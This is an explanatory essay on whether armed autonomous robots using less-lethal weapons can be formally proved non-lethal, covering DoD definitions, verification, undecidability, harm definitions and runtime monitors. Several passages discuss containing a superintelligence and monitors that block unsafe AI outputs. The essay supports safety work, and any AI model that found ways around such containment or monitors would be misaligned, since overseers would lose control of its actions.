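# Formal Guarantees of Non-Lethality for Armed Autonomous Systems

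## What "non-lethal" means and what a proof can promise

Less-lethal weapons, such as pepper spray, electric-shock devices and blunt projectiles, are designed to incapacitate or repel people while making death unlikely. Many makers and armed forces call them "non-lethal". A robot or drone can carry them, and onboard software can take over some or all of the decision to use them. Formal verification is a branch of computer science that proves mathematically that every possible run of a model of a system satisfies a stated property. Combining the two is attractive because it might produce a machine that stops people by force and comes with a proof that it will not kill them. The value of such a proof depends on what "non-lethal" means and on exactly what the proof covers.

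### The machines

The effector is the part of the machine that acts on a person, such as a spray nozzle, a pair of electrodes, a projectile, or the body of a drone that rams someone. Sensors such as cameras supply a picture of the surroundings, and software turns that picture into commands, one of which may fire the effector. *Developing Non-Lethal Weapons* (Burgei, Foley and McKim, 2015) mentions effectors beyond the usual police equipment, including glaring light that obscures vision and millimetre-wave energy that heats nerve endings.

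Machines with the same effector can differ in who or what decides to use it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the US armed forces, classifies them by the operator's role. A person actively controls a remotely operated platform from elsewhere. A semi-autonomous weapon may track targets, rank them and time its own shot, but an operator has chosen the individual target or the specific group. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It still counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can override it.

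The directive applies to both lethal and non-lethal force. So does the view that the Pentagon shares with the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, which the philosophers Lundgren and Wood call the standard view in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). However, a UN expert group's 2026 wording for *lethal* autonomous weapons adds that the engagement results in loss of life. The American definition may change, because in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that fuses sensor feeds and picks targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, alongside the drone that delivers the force.

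Autonomy makes verification easier in one respect. Software's decision to fire can in principle be inspected in advance, while that of a person firing by remote control cannot. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, calls this an opportunity that engineers should not waste, but warns that decisions written as explicit rules are much easier to inspect than those of a neural network.

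### An official label without a limit

The US Department of Defense directive *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013, last amended in 2018) defines non-lethal weapons as those "explicitly designed and primarily employed to incapacitate targeted personnel or materiel immediately" while minimising deaths, permanent injury and unwanted damage. Nearly every term in this definition concerns purpose or degree. "Designed" refers to the maker's intent, "primarily employed" refers to what the user mostly does with the weapon, and "minimising" has no number attached. The directive adds that these weapons do not, and are not intended to, entirely eliminate the risk of death or lasting injury.

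The 1996 directive it replaced, *Policy for Non-Lethal Weapons* (Swett, 1996), was blunter, stating that such weapons need not have "a zero probability of producing fatalities or permanent injuries". Properly used, they should cause significantly fewer deaths and permanent injuries than physically destroying the same target. That is a low bar, since the comparison is with a bomb or a bullet. The armed services also had to balance a low probability of death against a high probability that the weapon works. These aims conflict, because a projectile that reliably stops a large, determined man may badly hurt a small one.

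Engineers cannot design a weapon to meet a word like "minimising", so the Department uses a number. Burgei and colleagues, who worked at the military's Joint Non-Lethal Weapons Directorate, explain that non-lethality is measured by the "risk of significant injury". This is the probability that a properly used weapon leaves someone dead, permanently impaired, or in need of more care than self-aid or treatment in the field can give. The military users set the acceptable risk for each weapon, and the article's example is 5 percent at defined ranges. The measure excludes misuse. It also counts deaths together with injuries that heal, so two weapons could both meet the 5 percent requirement and differ greatly in how often they kill.

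The official label therefore describes intention and likelihood and sets no absolute limit on deaths. A weapon that kills someone is still classed as non-lethal if its makers designed it to minimise deaths and its users mostly employ it that way. Proving that a machine is non-lethal requires a more precise definition.

### How a proof works, and what it assumes

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) lists three inputs to formal verification: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. The environment model, or world model, is a mathematical description of the surroundings, including people, that the proof assumes to be accurate. The property, or specification, is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. A program called a verifier then determines whether the property holds for these models. If it doesn't,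 the verifier typically supplies a counterexample, a sequence of events that violates the property.

A toy case makes this concrete. Take a tank of irritant whose valve must never stay open longer than two seconds at a stretch. A small controller runs ten times a second. At each tick it either receives a request to spray or does not, and it keeps a count, *n*. The system model consists of its rules:

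- If the valve is shut and a request arrives, order it open and set *n* to 0.
- If the valve is open and *n* is below 18, add 1 to *n* and ignore any request.
- If the valve is open and *n* is 18, order it shut.

The assumptions in the world model are that requests may arrive in any pattern, that the clock keeps correct time, and that the valve starts shut and finishes closing within 0.05 seconds of the order to close. The specification is the two-second limit.

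The proof uses an invariant, meaning a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Here it is that *n* never exceeds 18. The count starts at 0. The first rule sets it to 0, the second raises it only when it is below 18, and the third does not raise it. An order to open therefore lasts at most 19 ticks, or 1.9 seconds, and with the closing delay the valve stays open for at most 1.95 seconds. The argument does not depend on when requests arrive, so it holds for every run, including runs that never end.

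A computer could reach the same answer by checking every case. The controller has only 20 states (shut, or open with a count from 0 to 18), each with or without a request, which makes 40 cases. This method is called model checking. Its weakness, as Luckcuck explains, is that the number of states can grow too large for any computer to search. Theorem proving, which works like the invariant argument above, can handle infinitely many states but takes more skill.

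One minute of operation contains 600 ticks and so 2^600 possible patterns of requests, a number with 181 digits. A tester tries a few thousand and hopes that the rest behave alike. If a programmer lets a new request reset the count while the valve is open, every test with a single request per spray still passes. The verifier detects the error and returns a trace in which one request arrives at the start, another arrives a second later, and the order to shut the valve comes only at 2.9 seconds.

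Testers, however, can use the real valve. Physical tests of robots are slow and can endanger the people running them, so engineers also rely on simulation. Even a crude simulation can work well. Luckcuck cites a field test that found 33 bugs in one robot, and a low-fidelity simulation could reproduce all but one of them.

If grit jams the valve open, the tank empties even though the controller orders the valve shut after 1.9 seconds, as proved. The proof is still correct, because it showed only that the valve never stays open longer than two seconds if it closes within 0.05 seconds of an order, and the jammed valve doesn't meet that condition. This is a conditional guarantee, one that holds only while its listed assumptions about hardware, sensors and surroundings hold. Luckcuck calls the difference between the design-time model and the real world the "reality gap".

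Engineers can narrow the gap. With a second valve in series, the proof needs only the assumption that the two never stick at once. Engineers can also add a runtime monitor, a small verified component that checks each command from a larger, unverified controller and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. A monitor would not help with the grit, because the command was correct. A flow sensor wired to an emergency shut-off would help, but the proof would then have to assume that the sensor works. Seshia and colleagues recommend choosing assumptions that the machine can check while it runs. Each of these repairs replaces an assumption with a more reliable one, but the proof always depends on some assumption.

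People are much harder to model than valves. Writing about self-driving cars, Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can even list all the variables in a busy street. The usual remedy is to assume the environment may do anything conceivable, but they expect this to produce far too many false alarms. The problem is worse for an armed robot, because its world model must also cover the body of the person it fires at. If the model allows any passer-by to have any heart condition, "nobody dies" becomes unprovable for almost any effector. If it excludes weak hearts, the proof may go through, but it won't cover the people most at risk.

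### Four things a guarantee could cover

Much confusion about "provably non-lethal" machines comes from running together guarantees about different things. There are at least four candidates:

1. The software's commands: the controller never orders the valve open for more than 1.9 seconds.
2. The physical output: the nozzle never releases more than a set amount of irritant at a set strength.
3. The injury to a person: nobody whom the machine sprays dies or suffers lasting harm.
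4. The use made of the system over years: the machine does not lead to more deaths or more force overall.

The controller proof above applies only to the commands. Predicting the physical output also requires facts about valves, tank pressure, temperature and wear. Engineers can measure and bound these quantities.

Predicting injury from a weapon's output requires facts about human bodies. Burgei and colleagues give examples. A requirement to warn people and briefly suppress their vision becomes a requirement for a certain intensity of light at a certain distance, but a laser's glare varies greatly with the brightness of the surroundings. A 40-millimetre projectile may reach a target beyond 100 metres but inflict unacceptable injuries. The link between dose and harm is statistical, so the natural claim to prove at this level is a bound on a probability, such as "at most one death in so many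 uses". Some verification tools handle probabilities, but the figures they start from have to come from injury data, and the proved bound can be no better than those figures.

Even a sound bound on the risk of each use does not settle how much harm the machine will do over years. If every use carried an independent 5 percent risk of significant injury, the chance of no such injury after *n* uses would be 0.95^*n*, which is about even after 14 uses and under 1 percent after 100. The machine's owners decide how often to use it and on whom, and those decisions are not in its code. Official policy also does not treat non-lethal weapons purely as a substitute for killing. The Department of Defense's 2013 directive lists making lethal weapons more effective among the things they can help a commander do. For example, a dazzling light that never harmed an eye could still hold a person in place while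 someone shot them with a rifle.

### Three routes of escalation

A machine that was non-lethal on the day of its verification can become more dangerous in three ways.

Repeated application is escalation within one encounter, when individually permitted doses add up to a dangerous total. The toy controller has this flaw. If requests keep coming, it sprays for 1.9 seconds, pauses for 0.1 seconds and sprays again, reaching 57 seconds of spraying in a minute without violating its specification. For electric shocks, Burgei and colleagues treated it as an open question whether a weapon could incapacitate people for longer than 15 seconds at acceptable risk. A better specification would cap the total at, say, four seconds per person in any ten minutes. The counting is easy to verify, but the machine must also identify people it has already sprayed and have a record of whether other drones have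 sprayed them since.

Later modification is escalation through changes to the software, settings or effector after verification. If someone changes the 18 in the controller's rules to 98, the valve stays open for 9.9 seconds. The old proof is still correct, but it applies to a program that is no longer running. Putting a stronger irritant in the tank is more insidious because it increases the danger to people while the code stays the same and the proof about commands remains valid. Software that keeps learning in the field modifies itself, and Seshia and colleagues conclude that verification must then either anticipate the changes or continue alongside them. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires new testing after changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. It also requires showing, before fielding, that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct unintended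 behaviour, which is a sensible safety rule but also keeps the weapon easy to change.

Widening use is escalation through policy, in which an organisation buys a system for rare emergencies and then uses it more often or for more forceful purposes. It can happen quickly, as in Lundgren and Wood's example of missile-armed drones on a reconnaissance-only flight whose human overseers switch them to "reconnaissance and strike" once they find the enemy. It can also take years and involve no change to the machine. A robot bought for hostage sieges and later sent to clear crowds may run the identical program, with every theorem about it still true. The Department of Defense requires a new senior review when the missions or targets of an approved autonomous weapon differ "substantially" from those that the first review covered, and officials have to judge when gradual changes have become substantial.

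## Theorems and definitions: whether "does not kill" can be stated and decided

There are two obstacles to proving that an armed robot will never kill. First, a theorem of computer science rules out any general test for whether a program will do harm, though engineers can largely design around this limit. Second, the proof needs a definition of "kill" exact enough for a computer to check. This second problem is more lasting, because applying the definition requires facts about bodies and surroundings that no theorem supplies.

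### Why no general test for harm exists

The argument starts from the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case. If a perfect halting tester existed, a programmer could use it to write a program, C, that takes the text of any program as input. C uses the tester to predict whether that program stops when given its own text, then does the opposite, looping forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". When C is given its own text, whatever the tester predicts about C is wrong, so a perfect tester cannot exist.

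To apply this to a weapon, take any program P and write a robot's software in two steps:

1. Run P, with no connection to the weapon.
2. If P ever stops, fire a lethal shot at the nearest person.

Assuming someone is nearby, this robot kills exactly when P halts. A general test of whether software will ever kill could therefore be used to determine, for every program P, whether P halts. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such test exists.

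In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues make this argument for AI in general and call the question the "harming problem". They construct a program that runs an arbitrary program and then a routine named HarmHumans. They conclude that nobody can fully contain a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best human minds), because a gatekeeper that let through every harmless program and no others would have to solve the harming problem.

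An inspector certifying an armed robot needs to show that it never kills, but simulation can only show that it does. If the robot ever kills, the simulation will eventually reveal it. If it never kills, the inspector will wait forever without being able to declare it safe.

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, had already applied the halting problem to armed machines. In their example, an engineer with a villainous past delivers the software for a railway switch, along with its source code. A robot guard must release her if the software can never send a train onto a track where people are working, and must detain her otherwise. The guard has all the information, nothing is random, and one choice is clearly right, yet no algorithm makes the right choice for every possible piece of switch software. In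 the military version, armed drones land on suspicious cars, inspect the autopilot's code and use deadly force only if the code is malicious. The mathematics is the same as in the harming problem, although there the robot is being inspected rather than doing the inspecting.

The engineer also promises that her software always finishes quickly. This rules out endless loops, but the guard still can't always tell whether the software is safe. Take any program P and build switch software that runs P for as many steps as its input has characters, then diverts the train towards the workers only if P has halted by then. This software finishes quickly on every input. A dangerous input exists exactly when P eventually halts, so to know whether there is one, the guard would again have to solve the halting problem.

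Rice's theorem (1953) extends the undecidability result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. Replacing "never kills" with "never injures" or "never sprays for more than two seconds" therefore doesn't make the question decidable if the test must work for all programs.

### Building only what can be proved

These theorems rule out a single test for all programs but still allow proofs about particular ones. The proof for the toy spray controller described earlier needed only 40 cases. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that people can control advanced AI, nonetheless notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the containment proof holds only for arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that verification works for highly restricted classes of programs and has been used in safety-critical applications such as train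 scheduling. They think this restriction makes it useless for a superintelligence, which would have to take in the state of the world and be able to run any program. They may be right, but a robot that decides when to spray someone doesn't need to do either.

A designer can therefore approve software only if it comes with a proof, and reject everything else. Alfonseca and colleagues expect some errors, however rare, in deciding whether a machine is harmful. That follows for a tester that must answer yes or no about every program. A reviewer who may reject a program without deciding whether it is harmful can avoid approving any that violates the specification, but will also reject some safe ones. For weapons this is a minor drawback, since a safe design that nobody can prove safe is sent back for redesign.

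Englert and colleagues recommend much the same policy, although they would prefer that nobody develop lethal autonomous weapons at all. Producers would have to supply a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Englert and colleagues also fear that governments will use the theorem to excuse a robot's crimes as "provably" unavoidable. The policy weakens that excuse considerably, because whoever fields unproved software has chosen to do so.

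Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, work the reply out in more detail. Engineers start with a finite set of components that they have proved acceptable and combine them only in ways that preserve the property. This yields an unlimited supply of systems, all with proofs. Engineers also force every system to stop after a limited number of steps. Finally, a "judge function" examines each output and swaps any unacceptable one for a harmless substitute. This is the runtime monitor of the previous section under another name. It suits a ground robot's weapon well, because there is an obvious harmless substitute, which is not to fire. (It suits a drone's motors less well, since a drone that does nothing falls out of the sky.)

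Guaranteed halting does not by itself make a system's other properties decidable, although Melo and colleagues write that it does. The railway software always halts, yet the question about it is undecidable because its input can be of any length. The claim holds when there is a fixed limit on the length of the input or of the run. Their own examples have such a limit, in the form of fixed-size inputs or a global step counter, and so does a robot that resets after each mission of limited length.

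There can still be too many cases for any computer to search, which is the weakness of model checking noted earlier. Melo and colleagues suggest aiming for about 2^80 possible states, the number that ten one-byte sensor readings allow. A black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2^10,000 possible versions. Verifiers can often treat large groups of inputs together, but it is more sensible to have the judge examine a few simple quantities, such as the duration of a shock and the number of shocks already given, and to leave the camera software outside the proof.

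*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) shows that even though all real hardware is finite, a general test remains impossible if it must cover every finite hardware configuration. Here too, an inspector could in principle still verify one specific machine. That approach fails for systems that modify themselves after certification, which the paper also covers, because the inspector would be vouching for programs that do not exist yet. Makers of an armed robot can avoid this problem by freezing its software or by requiring a new proof for every change.

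Loops reintroduce the danger of repeated application. Melo and colleagues point out that a model that always halts can become part of an agent that never halts, and that a judge defined for one output guarantees nothing about a sequence of outputs. As with the spray controller, the remedy is to cap the total dose, including doses from other robots.

Melo and colleagues take the judge function as given, and they say that defining it is the main practical difficulty. For a guarantee of non-lethality, that function has to define "does not kill".

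### A man on a staircase

Suppose a robot confronts a man holding a knife at the top of a staircase and fires an electric-shock weapon at him. The shock lasts no longer than permitted. His muscles lock, he falls down the stairs, and he dies of a head injury. Whether the robot killed him depends on how "kill" is defined, and computer scientists have proposed several definitions.

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to make Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being precise enough for a planning program. One of their constraints, dont-disturb, takes a condition such as "this man is alive". A plan satisfies the constraint if the condition, when true at the start, is still true after every step. The planner only compares predicted states of the world, so blame and intention don't affect the result.

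In the staircase example, whether the plan is allowed depends on how the programmers described the action "fire". If the description includes the fact that a person at the top of a staircase will fall and die, the plan violates the constraint, and the planner must look for another one, such as waiting until the man steps away. The plan passes, and the man dies, if the description says only that "the target cannot move for five seconds". The formalism also assumes that the agent knows the initial state completely, that its actions have predictable effects and that nobody else changes anything, but none of these assumptions holds in a stairwell with a frightened man.

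Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, start from causation. They describe a situation by variables and equations that specify how each variable depends on the others. Roughly, an action harms a person if three conditions hold:

- The outcome is worse for the person than a default level of well-being, which the user of the definition must choose.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.
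- The outcome is no better than what the alternative would have led to.

If the default is "unhurt" and the alternative is "hold fire", the robot harmed the man even though the shock itself was within limits, because death is worse than being unhurt and he would not have fallen without the shock. The default matters more for lesser injuries. If a police force sets the default to "bruised but recovering", a bruise no longer counts as harm, but death still does.

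The causal definition matters in a variant of the case where a second robot would have shocked the man a moment later if the first had not. He would have died either way, so a simple comparison of what happened with what would have happened suggests that the first robot did no harm. By that standard, a fleet could kill a man without any machine in it counting as having harmed him. Beckers and colleagues use a notion of causation that lets the analyst hold fixed the fact that the second robot never fired. The man would then not have fallen without the first shock, so the first robot did harm him.

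Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual Harm*, turn harm into a quantity. They compare the actual outcome with what would have followed from a default action, given everything that is known about what did happen. The harm is the expected loss of well-being, counting only the cases in which the person would have done better:

harm = expected value of max(0, well-being under the default − actual well-being)

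In this example, life scores 1, death scores 0, and the default is to hold fire. If the man would have had a 90 percent chance of surviving the encounter without the shock, the harm is 0.9. If the default is instead a rifle shot with a 60 percent chance of killing him, the harm drops to 0.4. A manufacturer would prefer the second default. The Pentagon made a similar choice in its 1996 policy, which compared non-lethal weapons with physically destroying the same target. In the variant with the second robot, this basic formula gives a harm of zero when the default is to hold fire.

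The formula does capture a difference that death rates don't show. In an example from the same paper, a disease kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, so 20 percent die. Another cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. The death rates are equal, but half of those killed by the second treatment, or 10 percent of all patients, would have recovered without it. Two less-lethal weapons could differ in the same way.

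The causal definition by Beckers and colleagues handles the staircase example best for assigning responsibility after the event. The measure by Richens and colleagues is easier to use in advance, because an engineer can try to keep its value below a limit. But all of these definitions start from a model of the world, so if the model leaves out the stairs, none of them will stop the robot from firing.

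A practical specification might avoid the word "harm". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) calls it a vague predicate with disputed borderline cases and suggests proxies that are easier to work with. "Never fire at anyone within three metres of a drop" is such a proxy. A computer can check it, given a sensor that detects drops. The rule would have saved the man on the stairs, but it would not save a man standing on ice or in a shallow pool. Engineers can add a rule after each accident, but they cannot prove that the list of rules is complete.

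Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of writing specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything that humans might want in every context. Handwritten rules for limited properties, like the one about drops, are at level 3. "Nobody dies because of this machine" is much shorter than a list of such rules, but it belongs near level 6, with the comprehensive properties that take substantial effort to formalise.

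### Guaranteed safe AI, and drones that need a proof to fly

Guaranteed safe AI, the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, has the same three parts as the verification described earlier: a world model, a specification and a verifier, which produces an auditable proof or probability bound. It is more ambitious because the world model must cover every future effect of the system that bears on the specification. The guarantee would therefore cover what happens to people as well as the robot's commands.

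They also rank world models from level 0 to level 5. A black-box simulator trained on data is level 1. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited are level 3, and models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical law are level 4. One system can use models at different levels. For the robot on the stairs, engineers might build a very good model of the circuit that delivers the shock and a much weaker one of the man.

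Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can model people both accurately and understandably, because people are so complex. They suggest listing a set of things a person might do and proving the specification for all of them. In the staircase example, the model would state that anyone shocked near stairs may fall, and the proof would succeed only if the robot never fires there. This method is crude, but it works without predicting what the man will do.

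Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how errors in the model weaken a proof. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n*. For a controller that runs ten times a second and a model that is wrong once in 10,000 steps, this guaranteed probability is 94 percent after a minute and less than 3 percent after an hour. Keeping it at 99 percent for an hour requires a model that is wrong no more than about once in 3.6 million steps.

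Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to build such proofs into the machines themselves. They imagine terrorists using AI to design a virus and drones to spread it. They propose safeguards at every stage of the attack, including control systems that keep the drones from flying without a proof of safety. Tamper-resistant hardware would check compliance with a formal rule before each physical action, an arrangement they call a provable contract. They want to protect military drones, among other devices, this way. Further rules would govern changes to these contracts, which addresses the problem of later modification.

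The scheme relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker only 300 lines long. So an untrusted AI can write both the drone's software and the proof, as long as people trust the checker and write the specification themselves. In 2023 they hoped that AI would soon become good enough at finding proofs. It has, so the remaining hard parts are the specification and the world model.

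They also argue that only a proof is sufficient. Gödel's completeness theorem states that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. This is compatible with the undecidability of the halting problem, because a systematic search will eventually find a proof if one exists, but no algorithm can decide in general whether one exists.

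By Gödel's completeness theorem, a first-order statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from them. If no proof of non-lethality exists, then the axioms allow a violation, though the real world may not. The theorem does not establish that the axioms, including those about human hearts, are correct, so someone still has to get them right.

### Whether a proof can reach the human body

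Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software engineer who maintained a widely used tool for testing programs, objects to these plans in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but considers many of the claims for it inflated. Even a small modern AI model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact would make verification simpler, but the conclusions would not apply to the real program. Adding a world model only moves the problem, since someone must then show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort listing specific threats and working out whether each is real.

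The talk's main example is another proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro, that machines which synthesise DNA should require a safety proof. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. An electric shock is simpler than a genome, but proving that it won't kill would be difficult in the same way. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes of a very simple cell's life. That cell was made of about two billion atoms, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all of them larger.

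Better simulation would not be enough, because the robot would also need to know the state of this particular man's body, including any heart disease and any drugs he has taken. Dalrymple and colleagues agree with the critics on this point, noting that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

Defenders of provable safety answer that a proof doesn't require simulating a body atom by atom. A physicist doesn't need to calculate a swinging pendulum's path to prove that it will never rise above a certain height, because its energy is limited. Engineers build reliable bridges from design rules and tables of material strengths, and a computer can check that a design follows the rules. Tegmark and Omohundro treat the errors in physical models as quantities that engineers should measure and bound. A DNA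 synthesis machine could refuse to make any sequence that lacks a digital signature from an approving organization, so it wouldn't need to work out which sequences are dangerous.

The last of these answers is the strongest, and it changes what the proof is about. For an armed robot, doctors and engineers would list the permitted conditions, such as one shock of at most five seconds, nobody near a drop and nobody in water, and the hardware would block firing under any others. Engineers could plausibly prove that the hardware does this, as long as they can trust the sensors. The proof would not show that people survive under the permitted conditions, which is still a medical question.

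The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Both accept that engineers can prove things about software and, with more effort, about the physical output of a device. They disagree about how much of that output's effect on the human body a model can capture. For less-lethal weapons the sceptics have the stronger case, because the harm happens inside a body about which the robot has almost no information.

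The comparison with bridges also has a weakness. Design rules work well for engineers who want the bridge to stand, but someone who wanted it to fall could probably obey every rule and still bring it down. An operator who wants to hurt people could look for hazards missing from the robot's list, such as a patch of ice. Defenders recognise this danger and insist that proofs must cover deliberate attacks. Some add that nobody should expose the public to a system whose safety they cannot provably bound. By that standard, an armed robot would have to stay in the laboratory until someone had established a sound bound on how often its weapon kills.

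### Settling for a probability

If an effector sometimes kills even when used correctly, an absolute guarantee that nobody will die is impossible. The alternative is to bound the probability that a use kills someone. The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues allows this. Tegmark and Omohundro mostly write in absolute terms, but they list proving such bounds among the problems researchers still need to solve.

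The most obvious way to bound a weapon's fatality rate is to count deaths in testing. If the weapon causes no deaths in *n* independent uses, testers can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one use in 10,000 is fatal, they would need around 30,000 uses without a death. The people in the test would also need to resemble the people the weapon will meet. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that people's behaviour can change once a machine is in service. For example, drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, and the safety record from earlier testing might then no longer apply.

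Redundancy can tighten a bound with little effort. If two sensors each miss a staircase once in 1,000 times, and their failures are independent, both miss it once in a million. The calculation no longer holds if smoke can blind both sensors at once, because their failures are then not independent.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to bound the probability of harm when nobody knows which model of the world is correct. The method keeps many candidate theories and weights each by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it fits the data. Each theory gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. A guardrail takes the highest of these probabilities among the theories that remain plausible and blocks the action if it exceeds a threshold. The paper proves that, under stated conditions, a cautious estimate of this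 kind is, with high confidence, at least as high as the true probability of harm.

Suppose that under one theory a shock kills one person in 100,000, and that under another it kills one in 100 people who have taken stimulants and one in 100,000 of everyone else. Until the data rule out the second theory, the guardrail has to use the higher figure for anyone who might have taken stimulants. This caution is appropriate, but it could keep the robot from firing at almost anyone for years, because deaths are rare and the data arrive slowly. Its owners would be tempted to drop the inconvenient theory. The bound also holds only if the true theory is among the candidates. If none of them includes falls, the bound does not cover a man who is shocked on the stairs and falls.

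In *Towards Provable Probabilistic Safety for Scalable Embodied AI Systems*, He, Jia and colleagues (2025) argue for probabilistic safety guarantees for embodied AI, which acts through a physical machine such as a robot or a car. They consider proving safety in every possible scenario ideal but impractical, because dangerous situations are rare, varied and hard to foresee. They propose instead proving that the overall risk of a system in large-scale use stays below a set limit, and lowering that limit over time. This is reasonable for self-driving cars, since a crash is a malfunction that engineers can make rarer. A less-lethal weapon is a harder case because it hurts people even when it works as intended, so better engineering removes only part of the risk.

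Even a low risk of death per use adds up, as in the earlier calculation for injuries. If police forces used such robots 200,000 times a year, a limit of one death in 100,000 uses would allow an average of two deaths a year. No theorem can determine whether that is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have such limits chosen through collective deliberation. For an armed robot, that deliberation would have to include the people it might be used on.

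## Machine-checked proofs about robots and aircraft

Engineers have proved properties of unarmed machines that move among people, including wheeled robots, factory arms and drones. The proofs cover where a machine goes and how hard it may hit someone. In a machine-checked proof, a computer program verifies every logical step, so any remaining doubts are about the model and the specification. Engineers could use the same methods to limit how much irritant a robot sprays at one person, but that limit fails if the robot loses track of whom it has sprayed.

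### Stopping before a collision

A robot's software makes decisions at separate moments, while the robot moves continuously. A model that combines the two is called a hybrid system. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, to prove that a broad class of controllers for wheeled robots avoids collisions if the controllers obey a distance rule.

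The simplest version of the rule concerns a fixed obstacle. A robot is moving at speed *v*. It can brake at a rate of at least *b* and accelerate at a rate of at most *A*, and up to ε seconds may pass between its decisions. In the worst case, it starts to accelerate and cannot brake until the full ε seconds have passed.

1. During that time it travels *v*ε + *A*ε²/2 and reaches a speed of *v* + *A*ε.
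2. It then brakes. Stopping from a speed *s* takes *s*/*b* seconds at an average speed of *s*/2, so the braking distance is *s*²/(2*b*). Here that is (*v* + *A*ε)²/(2*b*).

Adding the two distances and rearranging gives the condition under which the robot may accelerate:

distance > *v*²/(2*b*) + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*A*ε²/2 + ε*v*)

For a robot moving at 2 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s², accelerates at 1 m/s² and decides every 0.1 seconds, the first term is 1 metre and the second is 1.5 × 0.205, or about 0.31 metres, so the robot needs about 1.3 metres.

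The invariant in the proof is that the distance to the obstacle exceeds *v*²/(2*b*), the braking distance at the current speed. It is true at the start, when the robot is at rest and not touching anything. Braking preserves it because each metre travelled also shortens the remaining braking distance by a metre. Accelerating preserves it because the controller may accelerate only when the longer condition holds. KeYmaera completed 85 percent of the proof steps automatically, but people had to supply the invariants.

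The proof uses symbols rather than fixed numbers, so it holds for any values an engineer puts in. If a wet floor halves the braking rate to 1 m/s², the required distance rises to 2.4 metres. Mitsch and colleagues also proved versions that allow for errors in the robot's measured position and speed and for brakes that respond imperfectly.

Attempting a proof can also reveal that a design is wrong. KeYmaera's *Case Study*, a summary of robotics projects, describes a control algorithm for a surgical robot that operates at the base of the skull. The researchers proved that the algorithm was unsafe and worked out exactly what could go wrong. They then designed a replacement and proved it safe for all possible inputs.

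### When the obstacle is a person

No proof can rule out all contact between a robot and a person, since a person can walk into a parked robot. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove passive safety, meaning that the robot is stationary if contact occurs. Their model allows people to move in any direction and change course at any time, but never to exceed a maximum speed *V*.

The robot in the example needs up to 1.15 seconds to stop, including the 0.1 seconds before it can react. A person moving at *V* m/s may cover 1.15 × *V* metres in that time, so the safe distance grows by the same amount. It becomes 3.1 metres for someone walking briskly at 1.6 m/s and 8.2 metres for someone running at 6 m/s.

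This rule can immobilise a robot in a crowd. From a standstill, the example robot is not allowed to start moving if anyone who could walk at 1.6 m/s is within about 25 centimetres, or if anyone who could run at 6 m/s is within about 90 centimetres. The researchers also proved that a robot can get through an intersection safely, but they had to assume that other traffic keeps moving. That proof does not apply if a protester stands in the way, though the proof of passive safety still holds.

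A robot can stop directly in front of a cyclist and still satisfy passive safety. A stronger property, passive friendly safety, requires the robot to leave enough room for others to stop as well. It needs more assumptions about people, namely their longest reaction time and weakest braking.

Even the stronger property covers only the motion of the machine's body. It would matter a great deal for a drone that could ram someone, but a stationary robot can still spray, shock or shoot a person. A guarantee of non-lethality therefore requires proofs about the effector as well as proofs about motion.

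### Runtime monitors and learned controllers

The controllers in these proofs follow short, explicit rules. Many newer robots use neural networks that are too large to verify, so engineers leave the network unverified and put a runtime monitor between it and the motors.

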